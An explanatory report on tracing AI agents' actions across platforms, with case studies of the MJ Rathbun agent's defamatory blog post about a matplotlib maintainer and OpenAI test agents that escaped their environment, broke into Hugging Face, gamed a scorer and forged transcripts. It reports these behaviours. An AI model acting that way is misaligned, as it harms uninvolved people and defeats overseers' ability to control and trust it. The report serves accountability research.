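# Tracing the decisions of AI agents that act across many platforms: identity, audit trails and privacy

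## What it means to trace a decision to an AI system

An AI agent is software that uses a trained model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as filling in web forms, sending messages, calling other programs or handing part of the job to other agents. When an agent does something harmful or makes a mistake, someone usually wants to know which system did it and who is responsible for that system. Researchers call finding this out attribution, or tracing. It is much harder when a single task runs through several websites, accounts and firms than when the agent stays inside one company's software, because that company can keep all the records.

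In an invented example, Ana asks a travel company's agent to book her a flight to San José, the capital of Costa Rica, for under 500 dollars. The agent queries a search service for routes. It then asks a sub-agent, a second agent run by a different company, to compare fares, and receives a flight in reply. The travel company's agent logs in to the airline's site with Ana's account, fills in the form and pays through a payment firm that already has her card details. Two days later Ana notices that her ticket is to San Jose, California.

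When an AI agent books the wrong flight, asking who booked it raises at least four questions: which software acted, which running copy of it, who ran that copy, and on whose authority.

### Four questions in one

A model is the trained network that produces outputs, such as text in response to text, and it cannot log in to an airline by itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus two kinds of surrounding software: a harness, which turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back in a loop, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services. Many agents can run on the same model. Most of the 30 prominent products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so knowing which model was used does little to identify the agent.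 Ana's travel agent and the fare sub-agent may well share a model.

What each piece of software contributed also matters. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, keeps separate entries for the agent that selected an action and the agent that carried it out. Here the sub-agent picked the flight, but the airline dealt only with the travel company's agent, which bought it.

An instance is one running copy of an AI system, with its own history of interaction. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every instance an ID, and roughly compares an instance to one user's chat session. The travel company may use the same agent to serve ten thousand customers at once, and only one of those instances handled Ana's request. Instances of identical software can behave differently because users instruct them differently, one of them malfunctions, or an attacker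 hijacks one. If Ana's instance had read a web page with planted instructions, inspecting the other 9,999 might turn up nothing.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent. The travel company operates one agent and the fare company the other. The firm that hosts the model operates neither, although its computers do much of the calculating. The operator is sometimes harder to identify. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses assemble their own agents from templates. The *AI Agent Index* treats the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and its business customer, neither of which can fully control or see what the other contributes.

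The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, in this case Ana. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop for private errands is both operator and principal. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes the agent's authority as derivative. The agent has no authority of its own and acts for the account holder within the scope of her permission. Ana's permission covered Costa Rica and 500 dollars. Whether it also allowed the travel company to bring in the fare company is a question of delegation, the passing of authority from a principal to an agent and onward.

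*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reduces all this to two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to the principal, and requires that each be verifiable independently of the other. Ana's airline can identify a likely principal from the name on the account, but it cannot tell whether Ana or an agent took the action.

### What existing traces identify

The table lists five things investigators might find. The entries on tokens, accounts and system cards follow Chan and colleagues, and the caution about IP addresses comes from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which programs, rather than people, use a service.

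| Trace | What it is | What it identifies | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The number that lets a network deliver data to a connection | A network connection, such as a household's or a data centre's | Which of the agents behind that connection acted, and for whom |
| API token | A secret string that a program presents to gain access to a service | The user or device to which the service issued it | Which instance used it, and what the same agent did at other services |
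| User account | A login at one site | The account holder | Whether the holder or an agent acted, and which agent |
| User-agent string | A line of text in a web request with the name and version of a browser or program | The name that the sender chose to give | Whether the name is true; the instance and the principal |
| System card | A document in which a developer describes a system and its tests | A type of system | Whether that system had any part in a given action |

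The user-agent string in a web request can name the agent, but an attacker can copy that name. A website can check the name more reliably if the developer also publishes the IP addresses from which the agent connects. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the *AI Agent Index* had stable user-agent strings and published IP address ranges. Another 6 explicitly used Chrome-like strings and residential or local connections so that their visits resembled a person's. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, is about whether an agent must identify itself.

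System cards fail for a different reason. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model card, the equivalent document for a model, carries no technical guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes. Most developers also write only about the underlying model. In the index, only four products had cards specific to the agent.

The airline can match a time, an account and an IP address, and perhaps trace the decision to the travel company. It can't trace it further because the exchange between the travel company's agent and the fare sub-agent did not pass through the airline's systems.

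### Why several platforms make it harder

Each company in Ana's case holds a different part of the evidence. The airline has the form and the login, the payment firm has a charge, and the company that hosts the model may have logs of its inputs and outputs, tied to the travel company's customer account. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this the observability gap. The party on the receiving end can see what an agent did but not the model calls behind it, while the model's vendor can see the calls but not what they led to. Even a willing vendor has no efficient way to match an outside complaint to the right session among a great many.

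Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers create the same difficulty, and that investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and legal process. They worry about volume, because every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations and agents can produce incidents faster than people can work through them. An incident as small as one misdirected plane ticket would probably never be investigated this way.

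Identical copies make it harder to trace a decision to a particular system. According to Otsuka and colleagues, one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can copy them. Repeating the task later gives an investigator only weak evidence of what a particular copy did, because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

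An agent's parts can also change. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let users choose among models from different providers. Suppose the travel company switches to another vendor's model a week after Ana's booking. Its agent keeps the same name and logins but no longer uses the model that processed her request. Unless someone recorded which model was in use when Ana booked, no one can fully identify the software that acted.

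Sub-agents can be even harder to trace. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, describes coordinating agents that select specialist agents from other companies during a task. No human chooses the combination, and the company that runs the coordinator may not know which agents took part. Chan, Ezell and colleagues had warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

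Shared logins also make decisions harder to trace, because several agents that use one API key look like a single customer. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures from another source showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest let them use credentials meant for humans.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Two tools from cryptography recur in nearly every proposal for better traces.

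A hash is a short string that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Otsuka and colleagues list a hash of the weights as a typical way to identify a model, and a hash of the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape an agent's role) as a way to identify an agent. If the travel company had given an outsider the hash of its system prompt on the day of the booking, investigators could later ask for the prompt, recompute its hash and compare the two. A match would show that the company had handed over the same text, but not that Ana's instance ran on it.

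A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer has two related keys, both very large numbers. The private key stays secret, and anyone may have the public key. Software calculates the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if somebody changed the message after it was signed.

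An identifier is a string that refers to an agent, an instance or an organisation, but it proves nothing by itself. A credential is data that lets its holder prove an identity or a permission, often with a signature.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index whose web requests carried such signatures. A website can check each request against a published public key to confirm that it came from ChatGPT Agent, which is far stronger evidence than a name anyone can type. But the signature does not show which user's session sent the request, or whether that user wanted the purchase. Anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

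### The aim of traceable identity

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) sorts the available measures into three categories. Agent identifiers show whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that a deployer (the paper's term for the company that runs an AI system for users) can step in. Activity logs record inputs and outputs for use after an incident.

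Only monitoring might have stopped Ana's payment, for instance by holding it until she confirmed the destination. But monitoring does not require storing data, so on its own it may leave nothing to investigate. Logs provide a record, and identifiers help investigators match one company's log with another's. The paper did not call for immediate adoption of these measures. It warned that once agents do much of what people used to do, information about agents may amount to information about their users. It also acknowledged that people who run agents on their own hardware can bypass deployers.

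The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an international statement of AI safety research priorities. Its companion report on agents includes the aim of "traceable identity", which means being able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Verifiable identifiers and credentials are meant to let a counterparty check whom it is dealing with, an investigator attribute an action afterwards, and someone intervene when a system malfunctions. The credentials should be limited in scope and time, and the agent should be unable to pass them on. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory. Its description of traceable identity does not explicitly mention the operator, which is an unfortunate omission because the operator is often the one who can switch the agent off.

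Tracing an action is different from explaining it. Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility, meaning information about who uses agents and where, why and how they use them, from explainability, which concerns why a system generated a particular output. A perfect log might record that the fare sub-agent returned the California flight at 14:02 in answer to a request for "San José", but not necessarily what in the model's workings favoured one city over the other.

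Tracing a decision to an AI system does not by itself establish legal liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists what the law must be able to determine for every act of an agent: which legal person the agent acts for, whether the act was authorized, whether that person has the legal capacity to perform it, and what rights and obligations follow. A trace can supply facts about the person and the authorization, but capacity and the resulting rights and obligations are legal questions.

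A California statute in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that if agents from different companies form a chain and their interaction causes harm, the statute does not settle which company is liable. She wants every handoff between agents recorded, because without a record a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

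*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* goes further and argues that, however useful transparency and prevention may be, only a reliable path from an action to a definite legal principal carries legal force. A claim does seem to have to start with a named principal, but that principal may have done nothing wrong. A complete trace of Ana's booking would show a judge that the fare company's sub-agent proposed the California flight and that the travel company's agent bought it without checking the country. The judge would still have to decide whether the travel company had a duty to Ana to check, and who pays for the ticket.

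## The MJ Rathbun agent, whose operator could not be found

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh by name. Unlike Ana, who could complain to a travel company, he had no one to complain to, because he could see the account behind the article but not who ran the agent.

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Outsiders propose changes through "pull requests" on GitHub, a site for hosting and discussing code, and maintainers accept or reject them. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that a surge of poor submissions written with AI had led the project to require that a human be able to show they understood any new code.

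### A rejected contribution

On 10 February a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, belonging to an agent called MJ Rathbun, opened pull request 31132. The request, copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, proposed a small change, replacing one numerical function with a faster equivalent where this was safe. It cited a benchmark in which the running time fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Shambaugh closed the request. He later explained that he had found the speedup himself, run the benchmarks and written up the task so that a beginner could learn by doing it. The maintainers afterwards decided not to merge the change from anyone, because the speedup depended too much on the machine.

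The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog. In it, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI, attributed the rejection to insecurity and, according to Shambaugh, presented invented details as fact. A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), describes how the agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions with GitHub's command-line tool, wrote the article, published it and left a link under the closed request. In the same post, the agent complains that the project had merged a 25% speedup from Shambaugh but refused the agent's 36% speedup, although the 36% figure came from benchmarks Shambaugh had run.

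The agent later posted an apology and went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account of events.

### What outsiders could find out

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they wished. He wanted to know which model the agent used and what was in its SOUL.md, the text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. OpenClaw, released about two weeks earlier, is free software for running agents on one's own computer. Nobody answered for days, so he and others worked from public information.

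The GitHub account linked the code, the comments and the blog. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who covered the case on his blog, noticed a string of crustacean emoji in the account's profile. The emoji are a common joke among OpenClaw users, which suggested that the agent ran on that software. None of this identified the operator. Shambaugh points out that people can run OpenClaw without registering, and that Moltbook, a social network for agents, requires only an unverified X account.

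Shambaugh concludes that finding out whose computer such an agent runs on is impossible in practice. That seems too strong, because GitHub may well hold an email address and IP addresses for crabby-rathbun. The public cannot see these, but a court might order GitHub to hand them over. In his posts, Shambaugh mentions asking GitHub to preserve the account but does not mention any legal demand for its records.

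The blog added little because GitHub hosted that too, so there was no second hosting company with a customer on file. *Two Hours of War* mentions the folder in which the agent found one of its tools. The folder's name is typical of computers that run Linux, but a very large number of machines do.

Outsiders learned more from the account's activity times. A reader, Robert Lehmann, sent Shambaugh a spreadsheet that showed how to extract them from GitHub, and Shambaugh built a fuller data set. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. Few people could keep that up, so the pattern is good evidence that software produced most of the activity. It does not rule out that somebody typed one instruction in the eighth hour. Shambaugh also plotted activity by time of day, which might have suggested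 the operator's time zone. But the agent was often replying to other people, and he thinks the plot mostly reflected when Americans were awake.

Differences in writing style helped to separate the agent from its operator. The blog posts had features common in AI-generated text, such as bold type, lists and long dashes, and two pieces of about a thousand words each appeared too close together for a person to have researched them. The operator's eventual message had spelling mistakes and rambled more. Its apostrophes were curly, while the agent's were straight, which suggests that someone had pasted it in from a word processor. Style can indicate that a model wrote the article, but not whether a person had asked it to.

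The agent's own statements were the least useful evidence. In one comment it wrote that, after the incident, its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. But Shambaugh notes that it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

### The operator's message

Six days after the article appeared, someone claiming to be the agent's operator published a statement on its blog. To guard against impostors, Shambaugh had already asked any claimant to send him a string that nobody else would know, then post it from one of the agent's accounts. Doing both would show that the claimant controlled the account, without revealing their name. The statement on the agent's blog is much the same kind of evidence.

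The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to the operator's description, which Shambaugh quotes and summarises, the agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. It used several models from several providers. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them, blog about the work and set its own reminders, and otherwise sent replies of five to ten words. The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, and that when the agent reported bad reactions, they told it only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator as apologising if the experiment harmed Shambaugh personally.

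Outsiders have verified only that whoever wrote the statement controlled the blog. There are no public logs of the exchanges between the operator and the agent. One clause in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it appears in a series of denials, and the writer almost certainly left out a "not". The operator also published the SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to back down when it was right. A post by the agent contains the same text, except for several lines missing from the end. The match proves little, because the operator could have written both. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

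Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are his own judgements, and he was the article's target, though he sets out the evidence for each possibility fairly. Willison also thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but noted that prompting one to do it would be trivial. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both the operator and the model as unidentified.

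### An agent on a private machine

A company that hosts an agent can keep all the records, but with OpenClaw the user runs the central part of the system. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes OpenClaw as a gateway server and connected applications such as chat programs and browsers. OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files that both the user and the agent can edit, and it calls whichever provider's model the user selects.

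At each step, the software sends a model the standing instructions, the relevant memory and the latest events, and acts on the text that comes back. A provider sees only the requests sent to its own models. If one company's model read the rejection notice and a second company's model drafted the article, the first company would have a record of a routine exchange about code, the second would have a request for a blog post, and GitHub would have only the finished article. This is the observability gap that Chocron and colleagues describe, except that the provider's evidence would also be split between two companies.

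A single provider might still hold much of the agent's history, because agents often resend much of it with each request. Searching that provider's logs for "crabby-rathbun" might identify a paying customer. But an investigator would have to know which providers to approach, and those providers would have to have kept the logs. If the operator had used only models with downloadable weights on their own hardware, there would be no provider to ask.

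Only the operator's machine could have held the whole record, and even that record may have been incomplete. The operator could not say which version of the model had added or changed the lines in SOUL.md about standing one's ground and championing free speech, and assumed the file had changed gradually after the agent joined Moltbook. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, which might have shown when the lines appeared and where they came from. Even a cooperative operator can be unable to explain an agent's behaviour if the software overwrites the agent's instructions and nobody saves the old versions.

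### Telling the model from its answers

Without records from the operator, an investigator can still try to recognise the model by its behaviour, which computer scientists call fingerprinting. Models are trained differently, so they differ in the words they use most often, the requests they refuse and the mistakes they make. Researchers ask many known models the same set of questions under different system prompts and settings, and train a classifier on the answers. They then ask the unknown system the same questions, and the classifier picks the closest match.

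An early version was LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese published in 2024. It asked models about themselves, made requests that many models refuse, and sent some deliberately malformed questions. With as few as eight questions, it correctly identified the model version, out of 42, more than 95% of the time, even when the testers did not know the system prompt.

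In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun, Yida Yin and colleagues identified models without using special questions. They trained a classifier on ordinary answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, then tested it on answers it had not seen. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the signal was in word choice, and it remained when another model rewrote or translated the text. The classifier was much worse at distinguishing models of different sizes from the same family.

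These high scores depend on the correct model being among the candidates. A classifier trained on 2025 models cannot identify one released in 2026 until someone adds samples from it. In 2025, Will Cai and colleagues examined ways to check whether a provider serves the model it sells, and found that tests using only the text of the answers were unreliable when the provider had compressed the model or sent only some of the requests to a substitute.

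The model behind MJ Rathbun would have been hard to identify. The agent answered comments on GitHub, so anyone could have slipped it test questions, but if it did rotate between models, the one that answered on Thursday might not have been the one that wrote the attack article on Wednesday. Analysing the article itself avoids that problem. But it is a single text, written under instructions to be opinionated and to swear, and a classifier trained on polite answers to ordinary requests might misjudge it.

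Identifying the model with certainty would still not reveal the operator, because a popular model has many users and its fingerprint is the same for all of them. An investigator can use the fingerprint to learn which company to ask for records, but not if the model is one that anyone can download.

### Traceable operators or pseudonymous contributors

Shambaugh wants rules that make AI agents identifiable and their operators traceable and liable, with platforms required to enforce them. He argues that reputation acts as a check on behaviour. While he was writing about the attack, the news site Ars Technica published a story about it containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologised and the site retracted the story. Nobody could put such pressure on MJ Rathbun's operator. He also worries that one person with a hundred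 agents could harass thousands of people, for whom it would matter little whether the operator was malicious or careless.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces part of the abstract of a law article that applies five liability doctrines, including negligence and products liability, to agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. The article finds that all five fail because there is no one to hold responsible. Its proposals include registration, financial responsibility and a way to suspend agents. AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, also argues that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse, and favours tying agents' actions to registered identities.

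One argument against requiring AI agents to be traceable is that human contributors could lose their anonymity too. Many people who contribute to open-source projects use pseudonyms, some because of their employer or government and some because they fear harassment, and reviewers can judge code without knowing who wrote it. Even if the rule covered only agents, a site that couldn't tell which accounts were agents might end up asking everyone to prove who they are. Exposure can also harm the operator. Shambaugh found clues to their location and demographic group in a message from the operator, but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

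Pseudonyms were a risk before agents existed. In 2024 a programmer discovered that a trusted contributor known only as Jia Tan had planted a backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool. Projects have tolerated that risk because building trust under a false name took a person months or years of work. With agents it takes much less human effort, which is the best reason to treat them differently from people who use pseudonyms.

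Contributing code and publishing accusations probably call for different rules. Matplotlib's policy, as Shambaugh describes it, requires a human who understands the change, and a pseudonymous human can meet that requirement. Someone defamed by an article needs a person to hold responsible, and a pseudonym alone doesn't identify one. Anonymous credentials could in principle serve both purposes by hiding the operator's name unless a court or other authority has grounds to reveal it. But they would work only if operators enrolled, and an operator who runs an agent at home can decline to enroll, just as they can run the agent without an ID.

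## How the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. MJ Rathbun's operator could keep the agent's records private, but in this case both Hugging Face and OpenAI had extensive logs and were willing to compare them. Working out whose agents were responsible still took a week from the end of the attack.

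OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and some of the agents left the environment they were meant to stay in. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged activity on OpenAI's own systems. The companies matched their evidence on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July.

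### What each company knew

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, spread over many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). By 16 July the company had concluded that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the agents used. It thought they might be running on a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed, or on a model that anyone can download. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

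Hugging Face used AI to read the log in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later and fuller reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with records from its own platform. The earliest actions came two days before the intrusion, so Hugging Face probably could not have reconstructed the preparations from its own servers alone.

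OpenAI, by contrast, had transcripts of its agents' actions and written reasoning, but did not know that some of them described a break-in at another company. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, an alert on 27 June led responders to unusual activity by agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A second alert on 5 July revealed that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

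The alert on 19 July came from agents' actions against OpenAI's infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The discovery was therefore partly luck, since OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate if the agents hadn't targeted its systems that day. The observability gap can evidently exist even when one company both develops the model and runs the agents.

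### Three matching clues

While following up the alert, OpenAI's responders found that agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Hugging Face also said its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (the readable network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

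The matching credentials were suggestive but not conclusive, because OpenAI's agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI therefore says only that the match meant the two companies could have been investigating the same incident.

The shared account was better evidence because it held material about both Hugging Face and OpenAI's Artifactory service, which the agents had stored there between 9 and 13 July. Other people could also have used the account, since the agents had got into it with a leaked credential, but an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to keep material about both services together.

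Only the hostname pointed directly to an operator. Anyone can type a hostname into a file, so an attacker could have planted it to incriminate OpenAI. That explanation became very hard to believe once OpenAI found the same credentials and account in its own investigation. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July mentions neither the hostname nor the account, and published reports do not make clear when Hugging Face noticed them.

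OpenAI said on 20 July that the connection was likely. In its announcement the next day, OpenAI (2026) stated as fact that its models had driven the attack, and named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The three clues were things the agents had used or left behind, not identifiers designed for tracing agents. They were useful only because each company told the other what it had found.

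### Why a shared credential identifies only a group

The clues identified OpenAI as the operator but did not show which of its agents had done what. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running. Until early July, many of its research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, an ordinary design choice that made the agents harder to tell apart.

A login with that credential could therefore show that one of the agents sharing it had acted, but not which one. Investigators can sometimes narrow the group with a network address or a precise time, but only if they have a second log that distinguishes the agents.

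Separate credentials for each agent would help trace actions, provided that the agents didn't share them. But the agent that found the 14 Hugging Face credentials posted them where other agents could read them. When another agent used one, Hugging Face's systems would have linked the request to the account of a user who had nothing to do with the attack. Stolen credentials can therefore both hide the agent responsible and make an innocent person look responsible.

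OpenAI removed the shared Artifactory credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had used it to gain administrator rights. Removing it did not give each agent its own identity. One agent noted that it could browse the rebuilt service without logging in.

The agents also gave themselves names, which were even less reliable. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its assigned task, and a later agent with the same task chose a name that also began with PHASEONE. The outside investigators at first thought PHASEONE referred to a stage of a project.

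### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Investigators needed the transcripts to find out which agents had taken part. OpenAI gave access to three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and questioned nine of its researchers. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

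The investigators had two main sources. The first was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. It contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and the investigators sorted these entries into roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run. Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long.

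The investigators then linked the messages to the transcripts. For a given message, they searched the transcripts for the action that had written it and for agents that had later read it. This let them follow an idea from one agent to the next, which they couldn't have done with Hugging Face's logs or the message board alone. For example, Wijk and colleagues established that an agent called 38148c posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and found the first way into the company's systems early the next morning. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds more joined in.

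About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The count of 700 is an estimate from an AI classifier that searched every transcript for signs of participation.

Even with this much detail, it is hard to name one agent that decided to attack, because agents gave each other assignments and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work, directly or indirectly, from a single coordinating agent that had no authority to assign it. The original instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its assigned target, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The delegation chain therefore leads back to an agent, not to a principal who approved the attack,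 although OpenAI operated every agent in the chain.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's July announcement had said that the models wanted solutions to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so a solution would not have helped them. Hugging Face could tell from its logs which data the agents took, but it could hardly have inferred that they wanted to fool the scorer.

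### What the records could not settle

The investigators nearly based their report on a minority of the evidence. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and succeeded with only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much broader set, which it chose by simply searching for agents that had used the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right agent for another six.

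The investigators also had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts recorded only the approximate start and end times of each run. They looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but a few estimates were wrong by hours, mostly near the start or end of a run. Such an error could make an agent that copied a technique appear to have invented it.

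Some agents found ways to falsify their transcripts, making them show results that the recorded commands had not produced. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain such forgeries. All the forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones. The message board may also have had gaps, because agents had gained administrator access to its servers by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents deleted or edited much, but cannot rule it out.

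Tamper-evident logs, which reveal whether someone has altered an entry after it was written, would have helped with the second problem. They would not have solved the first, because a result that was already forged when it was logged would show no sign of later alteration. An independent record kept by the other party, such as Hugging Face's own logs, is a better check for forged results.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. Nobody could read the transcripts in six days, so agents running on this model did most of the analysis. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception, but were not confident that they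 would have detected it.

The investigators' independence from OpenAI was also limited. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model. They write that they stand by their conclusions, but that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions.

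They did not examine how OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, so the detailed account of the match comes from OpenAI. This is less of a concern because OpenAI was admitting responsibility, and Hugging Face's chief executive contributed a statement to the announcement.

### Delays in detecting, attributing and notifying

The delay between an intrusion and the day the victim learns who did it has three parts: the time taken to notice the activity, to identify the operator, and to tell the affected organisation. Better monitoring shortens the first part, while agent identifiers and logs that investigators can match shorten the second. The third depends mostly on whether the operator is willing or obliged to disclose what happened.

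Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, so it had noticed them within about two days. Identifying their operator took another seven days, which was most of the delay for Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it linked the intrusion to its agents. The alert that led to this discovery came eight days after the intrusion began, so most of OpenAI's delay was in detection.

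In the June takeover of Artifactory, by contrast, OpenAI noticed unusual activity within a day and knew at once which test it came from, but did not recognise the takeover until 5 July. It told JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory, about the underlying flaw on 6 July. Better identifiers would have made little difference, since the responders already knew whose agents were involved.

| Incident in 2026 | First access | Activity noticed | Operator identified | Outside party told | Days from access to notice |
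|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's Artifactory service | 26 June | 27 June | 27 June | 6 July (JFrog) | 10 |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face) | 9 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | — | 10 September (Australian government) | 84 |

Other affected parties had to wait longer than Hugging Face to find out. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It was still finding such cases and notifying the services' owners. It would then be up to the services to tell the account holders.

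Anthropic and Google have also disclosed incidents from tests of their own systems. Public disclosure dates are a poor measure of these delays. A company may tell the victim before the public, as OpenAI did one day ahead of its announcement, or it may announce an incident long after dealing with it.

The portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had by far the longest delay in the table, at 84 days. The dates of access and notice don't show how much of that time the operator took to detect the access and how much it took to report it. The delay would be the same whether the operator noticed nothing until September or noticed in June and kept quiet, but the first problem would call for better monitoring and the second for a legal duty to report.

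## The proposal to give every AI instance an ID

OpenAI's agents were hard to tell apart partly because many logged in with the same credential. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose that every AI instance should have its own ID and present it to the websites, companies and other agents it deals with. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one Boeing 747 and lets people look up that plane's maintenance and incident records.

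### What an ID contains

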